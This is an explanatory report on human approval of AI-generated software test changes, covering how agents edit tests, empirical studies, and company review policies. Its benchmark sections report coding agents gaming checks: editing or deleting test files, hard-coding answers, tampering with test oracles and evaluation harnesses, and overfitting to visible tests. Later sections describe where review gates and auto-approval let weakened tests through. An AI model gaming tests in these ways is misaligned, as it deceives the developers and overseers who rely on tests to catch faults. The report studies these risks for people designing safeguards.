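# Human approval of AI-generated changes to software tests

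## Background: tests, pull requests and approval before merging

Developers check a program with automated tests, short pieces of code that run part of the program and compare what it does with what it should do. If the tests pass, a team will usually let a proposed change merge, which adds it to the shared copy of the code from which the team builds its releases. Coding agents (AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose whole changes to a code base) now write and alter the tests as well as the program. Human approval is a safeguard that requires a person to accept an AI-generated test change before it takes effect. "Test change" here means any addition, edit, deletion or disabling of a test, or of the data and settings that tests depend on.

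### The parts of a test

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off every order above £100. A test of that rule, in the programming language Python, might look like this:

```python
def test_discount_above_100():
    basket = Basket()                  # set-up
    basket.add("kettle", price=120)    # set-up
    total = basket.total()             # action
    assert total == 108                # assertion
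```

The set-up creates a shopping basket and puts a £120 kettle in it. The action runs the part of the program under test, here the code that calculates the total. The assertion contains the expected result, £108, and fails the test if the total differs. Developers call a passing test green and a failing one red, after the colours most tools use to show the results.

Someone calculated the figure of 108 from the shop's pricing rule, not by running the program. A *test oracle* is whatever determines whether an observed result is right or wrong. It can be an assertion like this one, a stored expected output, a specification or a person. A *snapshot* is a stored output, such as text or a screenshot, that a test compares with the current output. A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, so a failure may not indicate a fault in it.

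Two measures describe how thorough a set of tests is. *Coverage* is the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. *Mutation testing* plants small faults, called mutants, in the program (a discount of 11% in place of 10%, say) and counts how many the tests detect. Tests can have high coverage and still miss most faults. Deleting the assertion from the kettle test leaves coverage unchanged, since the same lines still run, but the test then detects only crashes. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write and update tests, shows a smaller gap between the two measures. The passing tests that Claude Code wrote with the model Claude Opus 4.7 had average coverage of 76.8% and an average mutation score of 56.6%. Tests cannot detect a mutant in code they never run, which accounts for some of the shortfall but probably not all of it, since about 23% of the code was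 not executed and about 43% of the mutants survived.

### From an agent's edit to a merge

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model receives a task and outputs a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, edit it or run the tests. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model treats the task as complete. A typical task is to build a feature and make sure the tests pass.

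Suppose the shop tells an agent to take a further £5 off for members of the loyalty scheme. The agent edits the pricing code but leaves out the membership check, so every customer gets the £5 off. In the kettle test, the code now returns 103 instead of the expected 108, so the test fails. The agent can make it pass again by repairing the pricing code or by changing 108 to 103 in the test. Suppose it changes the test.

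| Stage | What happens to the change | Where a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The agent alters the pricing code and the test, and reruns the tests until all pass | A developer can refuse permission for an edit or a command, or interrupt the agent |
| Pull request | The agent submits both edits as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others see as differences from the current code | A developer can close the request or correct it |
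| Continuous integration (CI) | Servers build the program with the change and run the tests; everything is green | No person need act; a red result can hold up the merge |
| Review | A reviewer looks at the differences | The reviewer can ask for changes or withhold approval |
| Merge | The change joins the shared code | Whoever merges can decline; afterwards the team can only undo the change |

How well each of these stopping points works depends on the set-up. Permission prompts protect the code only if someone answers them carefully, and Robbes and colleagues note that trusting users set the software to accept every tool request automatically. Agents also tend to work in the background while the developer does something else, so a person may well first see the altered test at the pull request.

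Continuous integration (CI) will not catch this fault. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) describes CI as the process that automatically builds and tests software changes before a project accepts them. But CI runs the tests as they appear in the proposed change, so the edited test compares 103 with 103 and passes.

GitHub's post *Code review in the age of AI* recommends that authors first review their own changes with an AI tool, and that automated checks finish before a human review begins. This is sensible advice for saving reviewers' time, but it also means that the reviewer of the shop's change first sees a row of green marks showing that the checks passed. The post places responsibility for what ships on the developer who presses "Merge", and says that, from 2008 on, the merge button did not work without another developer's approval.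 The second claim is too strong for GitHub repositories in general, because approval is required only if a repository's administrators switch on a rule requiring it. Such a rule, called an *approval gate*, blocks a merge until a named kind of reviewer has accepted the change.

### Why a test change differs from other code changes

The agent in the example made two mistakes. If it had made only the pricing mistake, the kettle test would have failed and the team would have known within minutes. Its other mistake, editing that test, caused no test to fail and removed the only sign of the pricing mistake.

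Teams rely on tests when deciding whether to accept every other change, and usually no further tests check the tests themselves. A faulty test change therefore keeps causing harm after it is merged. If a developer later notices the lost £5 and restores the correct price, the kettle test will fail, and the correct repair will look like the fault. If the agent had instead replaced the assertion with one requiring only that the total be greater than zero, the test would pass for almost any price, and later pricing faults would go through undetected. Coverage figures would not reveal either problem, because the tests would still run the pricing code.

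A faulty program change can also go undetected, because a test fails only if it runs the faulty lines and checks the result, and often none does. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dipongkor and colleagues of 4,882 pull requests from agents, in which the existing tests covered 61.5% of the added executable lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. A coverage report can at least show where tests are missing, but it still counts code as covered when the test for it has been weakened.

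A test can lose its value without failing. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to how jsoup, a widely used Java library for reading HTML, indents its output. Several tests failed because their expected text no longer matched. Another test kept passing because it removed line breaks, which were what had changed, before comparing the text. It no longer checked the formatting, and the developer later rewrote it to compare the formatted text directly.

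Shang and colleagues then built a benchmark of 314 such changes from ten Java projects and asked seven combinations of agent and model to find the tests that needed work. They scored the answers with F1, which falls when an agent flags tests that were fine or misses tests that needed work; a perfect score is 100%. The agents scored between 45.7% and 49.4%. On stale tests that still passed, the average was about 36%, the lowest of any type. The agents mostly ran the tests, waited for a failure and fixed it, a method that doesn't find stale tests that pass. The scoring treats the original developer's edits as the correct answer, which is debatable. Models newer than those in the May 2026 paper may do better, but any person or agent who checks tests only when they fail will still miss these stale ones.

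Milanese and colleagues point out that adding a test is largely self-contained, while editing or deleting one requires the contributor to understand what the test checks and why that should change. They compared 18,375 merged pull requests with detectable agent involvement to 95,759 without, all from 391 Java repositories. For changes of equal size in the same repository, the agent-supported ones were more likely to add tests (1.50 to 1.58 times the odds) but less likely to modify them (0.70 to 0.76 times the odds) or delete them (0.51 to 0.77 times). This is mildly reassuring, because the edits that require the most understanding are relatively rarer in agents' work, but the comparison doesn't measure whether those edits are correct.

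### The scale of agent activity

Coding agents leave traces in a repository, including configuration files, co-author lines in commits (saved sets of edits), characteristic branch names and labels on pull requests. Robbes and colleagues searched for these traces in 128,018 active GitHub repositories and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of them had adopted coding agents as of 21 February 2026. The sample excluded copies of other projects, and each repository had at least ten stars (users' marks of interest), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the preceding three months. The researchers checked about 400 flagged items of each kind by hand and found few false alarms. Undercounting is a bigger concern, because developers can switch the traces off, and the agents' work is then counted as human.

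The share has risen quickly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) puts it at 15 to 19% in mid-October 2025. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) repeated the February analysis in early April and found that the share had risen to between 26.46% and 32.89%. Among projects that began after late August 2025, it was 71.83% to 76.15%.

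A repository counts as an adopter even if an agent touched it only once, so the share of pull requests started by agents better reflects what reviewers face. According to GitHub's annual Octoverse report, as summarised by EconoTimes in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, up from 17% in March. GitHub sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the figure. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an outside tracker, reports a share of 32.5% among the public pull requests it sampled up to 27 September. The two figures are of the same order, though GitHub's totals generally include private repositories as well.

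It is less certain how many of these pull requests change tests. In the Java projects studied by Milanese and colleagues, about 60% did, with or without an agent's support. But among pull requests of equal size in the same repository, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times higher for those with agent support. These projects may not be typical, since they all use Java and merge many pull requests of both kinds. Still, if only a fifth of September's 110 million pull requests changed a test, that would be 22 million in a month.

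### What an approval gate can and cannot do

A gate can block a change: the shop's change stays out of the shared code until someone authorized to approve it does so, even if all the tests pass. A gate can also delay a change, which holds up good changes but gives a colleague who knows the pricing rule a chance to see the request. It also assigns responsibility, because a named person accepted the move from 108 to 103 and the team knows whom to ask about it.

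Requiring approval does not by itself make the reviewer look at the change. The repository records an approval when the reviewer clicks, whether they studied the change for an hour or for two seconds. Developers GitHub interviewed for a post said they questioned AI-written changes as hard as their colleagues' changes. These are self-reports, and GitHub sells the AI tool.

The speed of merging gives some reason for doubt. In the sample of Milanese and colleagues, the median agent-supported pull request merged after 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the median human one, even though the agent-supported ones were larger (93 changed lines of Java against 52). Across GitHub, 90% of the pull requests that agents started in September merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those with no detected agent, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary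 of the Octoverse report. In February, the agents' share was 83%, which was lower than the share for pull requests with no detected agent.

None of this proves that developers were inattentive. Merge times do not show whether anyone read the assertion before the merge. The median repository in the Java sample had only three people submitting pull requests, and a developer who supervised an agent as it worked may have read its changes before the pull request was opened.

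## How AI-generated test changes go wrong

A reviewer judges a test change mainly from the diff, the page where a review tool compares the proposed files with the current ones. It shows removed lines in red and added lines in green, with a few unchanged lines around each edit for context, and omits files that the change doesn't touch. How much a reviewer can learn from the diff depends on whether the agent wrote a new test, edited an old one, deleted or skipped one, or changed something that many tests share.

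### New tests

A new test based on the shop's pricing rules for the loyalty discount would put the £120 kettle in a member's basket and check that the total is £103, after taking off 10% and then £5. This test is correct, but it also passes on the agent's faulty code, which gives everyone the £5 discount. Only a test with a non-member would expose the missing membership check.

An agent may write a test of what non-members pay but take the expected figure from the program's own output. If the program wrongly charges non-members £103, the test will require £103. It will pass now and fail when someone corrects the charge. A new test may also contain no assertion, in which case it fails only if the program crashes.

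A new test appears in the diff as added lines only. It looks harmless because there is no earlier version to compare it with and it doesn't weaken any existing test. But an expected value such as 103 looks the same whether the agent calculated it from a pricing rule or copied it from the code's output. A reviewer has to go back to the rule to find out which.

### Edited tests

If the shop raises its discount from 10% to 15%, someone has to make this edit to the kettle test:

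```diff
-    assert total == 108
+    assert total == 102
```

The agent that forgot the membership check changed 108 to 103 on the same line. This edit makes the test accept a fault, while the other keeps the test consistent with a decision by the shop. The edits differ by a single digit, and nobody can tell which is right from the file alone because it doesn't record the shop's decision.

An edit can also loosen the comparison in an assertion, or leave the assertion alone and change the set-up so that the test no longer reaches the case its author intended. A diff shows a loosened assertion as a changed line, but an altered set-up is harder to spot because the assertion, which a careful reviewer looks for first, hasn't changed.

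### Deleted and skipped tests

When the shop abolishes its discount, the kettle test has nothing left to check and should be deleted. Milanese and colleagues cite a study of six Java programs by Pinto and colleagues, which predates coding agents, in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. Deleting a test is a mistake when the code is still there and the test was failing for a good reason, because any fault that only this test could detect will then go unnoticed.

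A skipped test is harder to notice than a deleted one. Deleting a test shows all of its lines in red, while skipping it may add only one green line, a marker that tells the testing tool not to run the test. Teams sometimes have good reason to skip a test, for example while an outside service it needs is down. But a skipped test doesn't make the run fail, and nobody is required to remove the marker when the service returns.

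### Shared test machinery

Tests in a large project rely on shared parts, including fixtures, snapshots and configuration files. A *fixture* is set-up code or data that several tests use, such as a sample product catalogue. Configuration files determine which tests run, how long each may take and what counts as a failure.

Tests sometimes need legitimate updates. Redesigning an online shop's order page, for example, can make hundreds of snapshots (saved copies of the expected output) out of date at once. Developers usually have the testing tool regenerate them from the current output. The tool saves whatever the program now produces, so if one page shows a wrong total, that total becomes the expected one.

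One line in a fixture or configuration file can change what dozens of tests check, or stop them from running. The text of those tests stays the same, so none of them appears in the diff. The reviewer sees only a small edit to a file that may not have "test" in its name. When snapshots are regenerated, the reviewer instead gets thousands of machine-written lines, which review tools often collapse by default.

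### What agents change in ordinary projects

Milanese and colleagues' study of Java repositories gives the best available picture of how often agents make the first three kinds of change. It reports most comparisons as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For pull requests that change 50 lines of Java in a typical repository, the researchers' model predicts that 56.4% of those with agent support change test code, against 43.8% of those without. The odds are therefore 1.29 (56.4 to 43.6) with an agent and 0.78 (43.8 to 56.2) without one, which gives the reported odds ratio of 1.65, allowing for rounding. The share of pull requests that change test code is about 29% higher with agent support, not 65% higher.

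The comparison between agents and developers has to be made within each repository, because pooling projects can hide or even reverse a difference. In a hypothetical project that tests nearly everything, developers change tests in 80 of their 100 pull requests and agents in 9 of 10. In a second project that rarely tests, developers change tests in 2 of 10 and agents in 30 of 100. Agents have the higher share in both projects, 90% against 80% and 30% against 20%. When the two are pooled, however, the agents' share is 39 of 110 (35%) and the developers' is 82 of 110 (75%), because the agents did most of their work in the project that rarely tests.

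The real data had a similar pattern. When all repositories were pooled, about 60% of pull requests changed test code, with or without an agent. But agents were most active in repositories where pull requests changed tests less often. Within individual repositories, the share of pull requests that changed tests was higher with agent support in 272 and lower in 114.

The table shows the shares of pull requests that Milanese and colleagues predict for a typical repository, first without an agent and then with one. They count a test as linked if it calls program code that the same pull request changes.

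| The pull request | In changes to tests only | For linked tests | For other tests in changes that also alter the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds a test | 40.3% → 46.9% | 34.5% → 43.3% | 47.3% → 57.7% |
| modifies a test | 72.6% → 66.1% | 26.4% → 21.7% | 52.8% → 44.9% |
| deletes a test | 8.1% → 4.6% | 4.6% → 3.7% | 7.2% → 4.6% |

Agents and developers differ least in how often they delete linked tests, where the program change often removes the tested code and so forces the deletion. Agents seem to delete tests mainly when they have to and leave optional cleanup to people, although the researchers did not check whether the tested code had been removed. In pull requests that also change the program, both groups rarely delete tests when fewer than 100 lines change. At 1,000 lines, developers delete unlinked tests in 14.2% of these pull requests and agents in 9.2%.

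These averages may not hold for a particular team. The researchers estimate that agents modify tests more often than developers do in 26 to 31% of repositories, and delete them more often in 8 to 30%, depending on the context.

Milanese and colleagues found little that looks alarming in the tests themselves. Of the tests that agent-supported pull requests added, 6.4% had no check of their own, compared with 10.6% of those that other pull requests added. This may be partly because developers more often put their checks in helper code, which the count ignores. Of the existing tests that pull requests modified, 0.79% lost every check in the agent-supported group (458 tests), compared with 0.49% in the other group (1,658 tests). However, the statistical model for a typical repository points strongly in the opposite direction. The losses are concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless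 moves of checks into helper code. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do, which seems right.

The researchers counted a rewritten assertion as one removed and one added, so the agent that changed 108 to 103 in the kettle test would count as having added an assertion. Agent-supported pull requests added at least one assertion to 23.5% of the tests they modified, compared with 19.6% for other pull requests, but the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that they strengthened more tests.

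### Two further studies of agents' tests

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July, partly because people were using different agents. The January figure comes entirely from Devin, whose share was still only 34% in July, when Cursor's was 23%. By then OpenAI's Codex, which first appears in the May data, accounted for 9,089 of the month's 13,139 pull requests. The share of Codex's pull requests that changed tests rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, so either Codex or the way people used it also changed.

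How often an agent touches tests also depends on the type of task. Codex touched tests in 55% of its pull requests for new features and 8% of those for documentation. Haque and colleagues had no human comparison group and did not count deletions, so their figures can't show whether agents remove tests more readily than people do.

Researchers found that tests often change again while a pull request is open. Where Devin had changed tests only in its first version, those tests were later revised in 59% of cases, compared with 4% for Codex. The later edits may be the agent's or a person's. A reviewer who read the tests on the first day may therefore not have read the version that was merged.

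*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of the tests. The researchers automatically analyzed 179,732 Python test files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's, without running the tests. They classed assertions as strong if they require a specific value or error, and weak if they check only that something exists or is true. The share of strong assertions was 88.1% in the human files and 85.4% in a sample of the agents' files.

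This result is unusable as a comparison, as the paper's own limitations section acknowledges. The analysis could not detect the plain `assert` statements that Python developers write for pytest, a popular testing tool. It would have missed the assertion in the kettle test, which takes that form. It detected assertions in only 1,730 of the humans' files (about 7%) and in about 16% of the agents' files.

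The findings on edge cases (unusual inputs such as zero or an empty list, where programs often fail) are somewhat more informative. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of the agents' files and 11.2% of the human ones, and an empty list or similar collection appeared in 14.9% and 8.1%. On average, an agent's file contained 0.62 of five such categories, and a human file contained 0.32. However, the analysis counted only values written directly into a call and missed any first stored under a name. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this may undercount edge cases in human tests in particular. The score is also not adjusted for file length, although longer files have more room for unusual inputs.

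To assess flakiness, the researchers searched for code that often makes tests unreliable, such as random numbers or access to files on disk. They found an average of 0.41 such patterns per file from agents and 0.30 per file from people. These patterns are only a warning sign. The researchers planned to run a sample of suspect tests 100 times each to see which were flaky, but they report only the pattern counts.

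The three studies contain little data on shared test machinery, so there is almost no evidence on how agents compare with people for the kind of change that can affect the most tests at once. Haque and colleagues excluded several file types common in configuration and stored data. Milanese and colleagues measured only Java code, so their count usually misses regenerated snapshots and changed settings too. Of the pull requests with test changes that they could analyse, 16% altered only the code around individual tests and set-up methods.

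### Tampering and overfitting in benchmarks

Researchers have also looked directly for *reward hacking*, in which a system achieves a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A coding agent's score is usually whether the tests pass. Milanese and colleagues cite two earlier reports of agents that edited or deleted failing tests to get a passing result: Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *ImpossibleBench* by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini.

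Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, first published in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, gives an agent 154 hard programming problems and lets it view and edit the tests. Two automatic checks and a panel of five language models flagged suspicious runs, and a person then reviewed each one. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the rates were as follows:

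| Behaviour | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in answers to particular tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Submitted a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Modified the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Changes to the tests themselves were rare, and none hid a fault, since Gemini had solved the problem correctly in every case. Gabor and colleagues suspect that it deleted tests because it had been trained to tidy up temporary files. In a real repository, such deletions would still remove the team's protection against later faults, so a reviewer cannot ignore them just because the program works.

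On the other nine problems, the tests were defective. They rejected some correct answers or broke the rules of the problem, so an agent could work honestly and still fail. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the increase from about 1% is large. It suggests that the danger is greatest when a test is wrong or out of date and the agent has been told to make every test pass.

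Newer versions of all three models have since been released. Gabor and colleagues also tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same set-up and found no significant overall trend over time. The rate fell with newer releases among Anthropic's reasoning models, but the researchers could not rule out that the behaviour had merely moved to tasks harder than those in their fixed set.

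*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) reports higher rates for a Qwen-Turbo model still in training. An automated review classified the model's behaviour as it attempted software repair tasks. It found "test-oracle tampering" (interfering with whatever decides whether a result is right) in 3.69% of attempts and "evaluation-harness tampering" (interfering with the software that runs the tests) in 8.25%. It also found overfitting to the visible tests in 30% of attempts, meaning the model shaped its solution around those tests rather than the task.

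The model passed the final check in 59.99% of all attempts, but in only 47.29% of those with oracle tampering and 41.47% of those with harness tampering. The Qwen Team had already closed several known loopholes, and credits this with removing the advantage of tampering. The lower pass rates would fit equally well if the model tampered mostly on the hardest tasks, when it was already failing. The figures also come from one developer's model during training, when passing the tests earned the reward, so they are weak evidence of how often a finished product would tamper.

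*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a related problem that involves no change to the tests. The researchers gave agents 30 large tasks, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering one at a time, and a hidden test would use both in a single query.

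Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. They did much worse on the hidden tests, where Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap was smaller for more capable models, but none eliminated it. It also grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size (the abstract says 28), although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

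Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong. The gap includes deliberate exploits, such as a supposed compiler that had memorised the test inputs, but also features that work alone and fail together because the agent integrated them badly. A hurried human programmer could produce the second kind of failure without trying to game the tests. The cause matters less to a reviewer than the fact that a badly broken program can pass its tests even when nobody has changed them. If the agent also writes the tests, it may check each feature separately and miss the same integration failures.

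### Fewer deletions, yet tampering under pressure

Agents delete and modify tests less often than people do in ordinary projects, but some agents tamper with tests or work around them in benchmarks. These findings are compatible because the researchers observed different things.

Milanese and colleagues studied only merged pull requests, so they could not count weakened tests that developers caught before merging. A benchmark such as *EvilGenie* records every attempt, including those a developer would have caught. The tasks also differ, because developers can give an agent self-contained work that it is likely to finish, whereas benchmark designers pick problems that many agents fail. The results on defective tests suggest that failing at a task leads agents to weaken tests.

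The frequency of a change also doesn't show how often it is wrong. In the table, about 72 of every 1,000 pull requests made without an agent delete a test unrelated to the program change, compared with about 46 of every 1,000 made with one. Nobody has measured how many of these deletions hide a fault. If, to use invented numbers, 2 of the 72 did and 4 of the 46 did, the agent-supported work would contain fewer deletions but twice as many harmful ones. The project data show which edits a reviewer of Java code can expect to see and how often, but not whether the edits were right or why someone made them.

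Benchmarks show that agents can tamper with tests and that the rate depends heavily on the task and the model, but a team can't get the rate for its own repository from them. A team would be guessing if it applied the 3.69% from Qwen's training runs to its own pull requests, or if it took the lower deletion rate in Java projects as proof of safety.

To settle the matter, a study would have to include the pull requests that reviewers rejected or corrected, and compare each changed test expectation with what the software was supposed to do. Milanese and colleagues leave part of this, separating what agents first produce from what review corrects, to future work.

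## Deciding which test changes a person must approve

A team has to decide which test changes need a person's approval without knowing how often its own agents' test changes do harm. Companies have tried or proposed four broad policies: a person approves every change, a senior engineer signs off AI-assisted changes, a person approves only high-risk changes, or automatic checks replace approval. Most of the public argument is about code in general, and some of it doesn't hold for changes to tests.

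### A person approves every change

This policy avoids sorting errors because nobody sorts the changes. The one-line edit from 108 to 103 in the kettle test looks trivial, but it would at least reach a reviewer. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI systems that developers want, developers asked for help writing missing tests but did not want the system to check in its tests automatically or judge its own output. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same model context may share the same errors. It recommends that people review AI-generated tests, especially those that protect critical logic or replace existing tests.

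The main objection is that people can't read that much. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, reports that engineers at his company, Mergify, went from 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026. Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, argues that overloaded reviewers keep clicking "approve" after they have stopped understanding the changes. Mergify sells merge automation and Bristowe writes for a vendor of release software, so both writers have an interest in the conclusion, but the survey supports the same conclusion.

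Some companies keep a human reviewer and try to make the job easier. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a software company where a bot rates how much human effort each pull request needs, from minimal to high, but a person always signs off. This saves time on routine work, but it would do little to help with the kettle test if the bot rated a one-line edit "minimal" and the reviewer only glanced at it.

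AI has helped create about three-quarters of the new code at Docusign, which makes software for signing agreements, according to IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*. The company's guidelines require proof that the author tested the code before human review, AI labels on pull requests, and mutation testing. Human reviewers remain accountable for what reaches production. Mutation testing is the most useful of these requirements for a test change, because it can expose a deleted assertion. IT Brew gives no figures on how many faults the guidelines have caught.

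### A senior engineer signs off AI-assisted changes

An experienced engineer is more likely to know that 108 came from a pricing rule and to ask why it changed. The policy also focuses review on the changes that worry the team most.

Amazon is the best-known case, though the company disputes it. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* (The Decoder, March 2026) reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. It drew on the Financial Times, which had obtained an internal email about outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours.

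Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says that one incident involved an AI tool, which had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. The company also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon has provided no data that would let outsiders analyse the causes of the incidents.

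NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites a Business Insider report on internal documents in which an Amazon executive announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail business. The policy covered roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers. It would be compatible with Amazon's denial, since it selects changes by what the system does, regardless of whether an AI tool helped write them.

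Whatever Amazon did, requiring senior sign-off on test changes has weaknesses. It works only if the team knows which changes are AI-assisted, and developers can stop agents from leaving traces. A senior engineer from another team may know less about the loyalty scheme than the junior engineer who runs it. And if the rule applies only to junior and mid-level staff, a senior engineer's agent can change 108 to 103 without anyone else's approval.

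### A person approves only high-risk changes

Sorting changes by risk lets reviewers focus on those where a mistake would do the most harm. Of the 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 50% said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. The remaining changes go through *auto-approval*, in which a rule or an AI reviewer allows the merge without a person's approval.

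In May 2026 the software company Mirage explained why it no longer required human review on most pull requests. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* says that the volume of code changes, adjusted for headcount, had risen by 146% in a year, and approvals had become the bottleneck. The company worked out a replacement with its auditors, because it has to meet SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data. It works as follows:

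1. A script compares the changed files with a list of high-risk locations, such as login tokens, database migrations and infrastructure settings.
2. If any file matches, a person other than the author must approve the whole pull request.
3. If none matches, an AI reviewer can approve it. Any recommendation short of a clear approval counts as a request for changes.
4. Each week, a person reviews every merge that the AI reviewer approved.

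The condensed list that Mirage published has no entry for tests. A change to a test in one of the listed folders would go to a person, but the change to the kettle test could go to the AI reviewer, and a person might not see that 108 had become 103 until days after the merge.

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses an AI classifier that reads each change and sorts it by risk. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's account, low-risk changes such as documentation need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest code needs two. A second classifier can still request human review when the risk level does not require it. This is a shift from March 2026, when Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said its review tool would not approve pull requests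 because that was "still a human call".

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system called RADAR, which combines fixed rules, a machine-learned score that predicts whether a change will cause an incident, and an AI reviewer. RADAR had merged 331,720 changes at the time of the paper. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight, a related open-source system, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

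RADAR treats tests inconsistently. Its AI reviewer counts added tests as a sign of safety and test updates as a safe pattern. But RADAR excludes any of Meta's preset agent tasks whose name contains "test", so that agents can't change test infrastructure without human oversight. An agent working on a task with another name could still update a test, and the reviewer could treat the update as safe.

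Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes (a revert undoes a merged change) and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so their rates should be lower even if its review adds nothing, and Adams and colleagues say the figures are not causal estimates. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. The team made other changes over that period, so it's unclear how much of the fall is due to the approval tiers.

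Reverts and incidents are also poor measures of whether a test change was safe. An agent might weaken the kettle test in June without breaking anything. If someone else merges a pricing fault in August that the original test would have caught, customers pay the wrong price and the team reverts the August change, but the June change still counts as a success. A company could therefore auto-approve many harmful test changes and see no rise in the reverts or incidents it attributes to them.

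### Automatic checks replace approval

Codacy's *Code Review Is Dead* goes further in favoring automatic checks over human review. It argues that people are bad at proving code correct by reading it, and that requiring overloaded reviewers to click "approve" gives false confidence. Automatic checks, by contrast, apply the same rules to every change within minutes and record what ran and what passed. Codacy sells such checks, but it still wants people to review high-risk changes, including those to payments, access control and the files that instruct coding agents.

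Danjou writes, "The test suite is the first reviewer now." That is a reasonable argument for changes to the program, but not for changes to the tests, because the agent is then editing the suite that is supposed to check its work. Codacy's example of a low-risk change involves a utility function with 95% test coverage and no security findings. If an agent deleted every assertion about that function, its coverage would still be 95%.

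Some automatic checks don't depend on whether the changed test passes. Milanese and colleagues recommend two lightweight ones for agent-supported pull requests: checking whether a modified test still contains an assertion and, when a pull request only adds tests, checking which part of the code the new tests exercise. The assertion check would catch a test that no longer checks anything, but would miss the kettle test's change from 108 to 103 because the assertion is still there. Such checks can help a team sort changes, but they can't determine what the shop's price should be.

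### Where practitioners disagree

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review. They drew a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones and used a language model to label the claims in them. They then used these labels to build a map of 67 relationships, largely by hand. One example is that a heavier review load makes reviewers read less deeply. They marked three of the relationships as contested.

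According to the study, full automation makes review faster, but practitioners disagree about how it affects quality and security. Supporters say AI reviewers catch real defects, including some that span several files. Critics say these tools catch style problems, miss faults that appear only under heavy load, and create false confidence.

Practitioners also disagree about whether approval rules slow a team down. Agarwal and colleagues think that requiring approval for every change adds delay, while requiring it only for material changes lets routine work through quickly. This could plausibly explain the disagreement, but they present their whole account as a theory for others to test.

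The study's 3,100 opinions are a count of documents rather than people, and they do not establish which view is more common. Vendors and early adopters write a disproportionate share of such material, and AI may have written some of it. The study is therefore useful for identifying what people argue about, but it is weak evidence of who is right.

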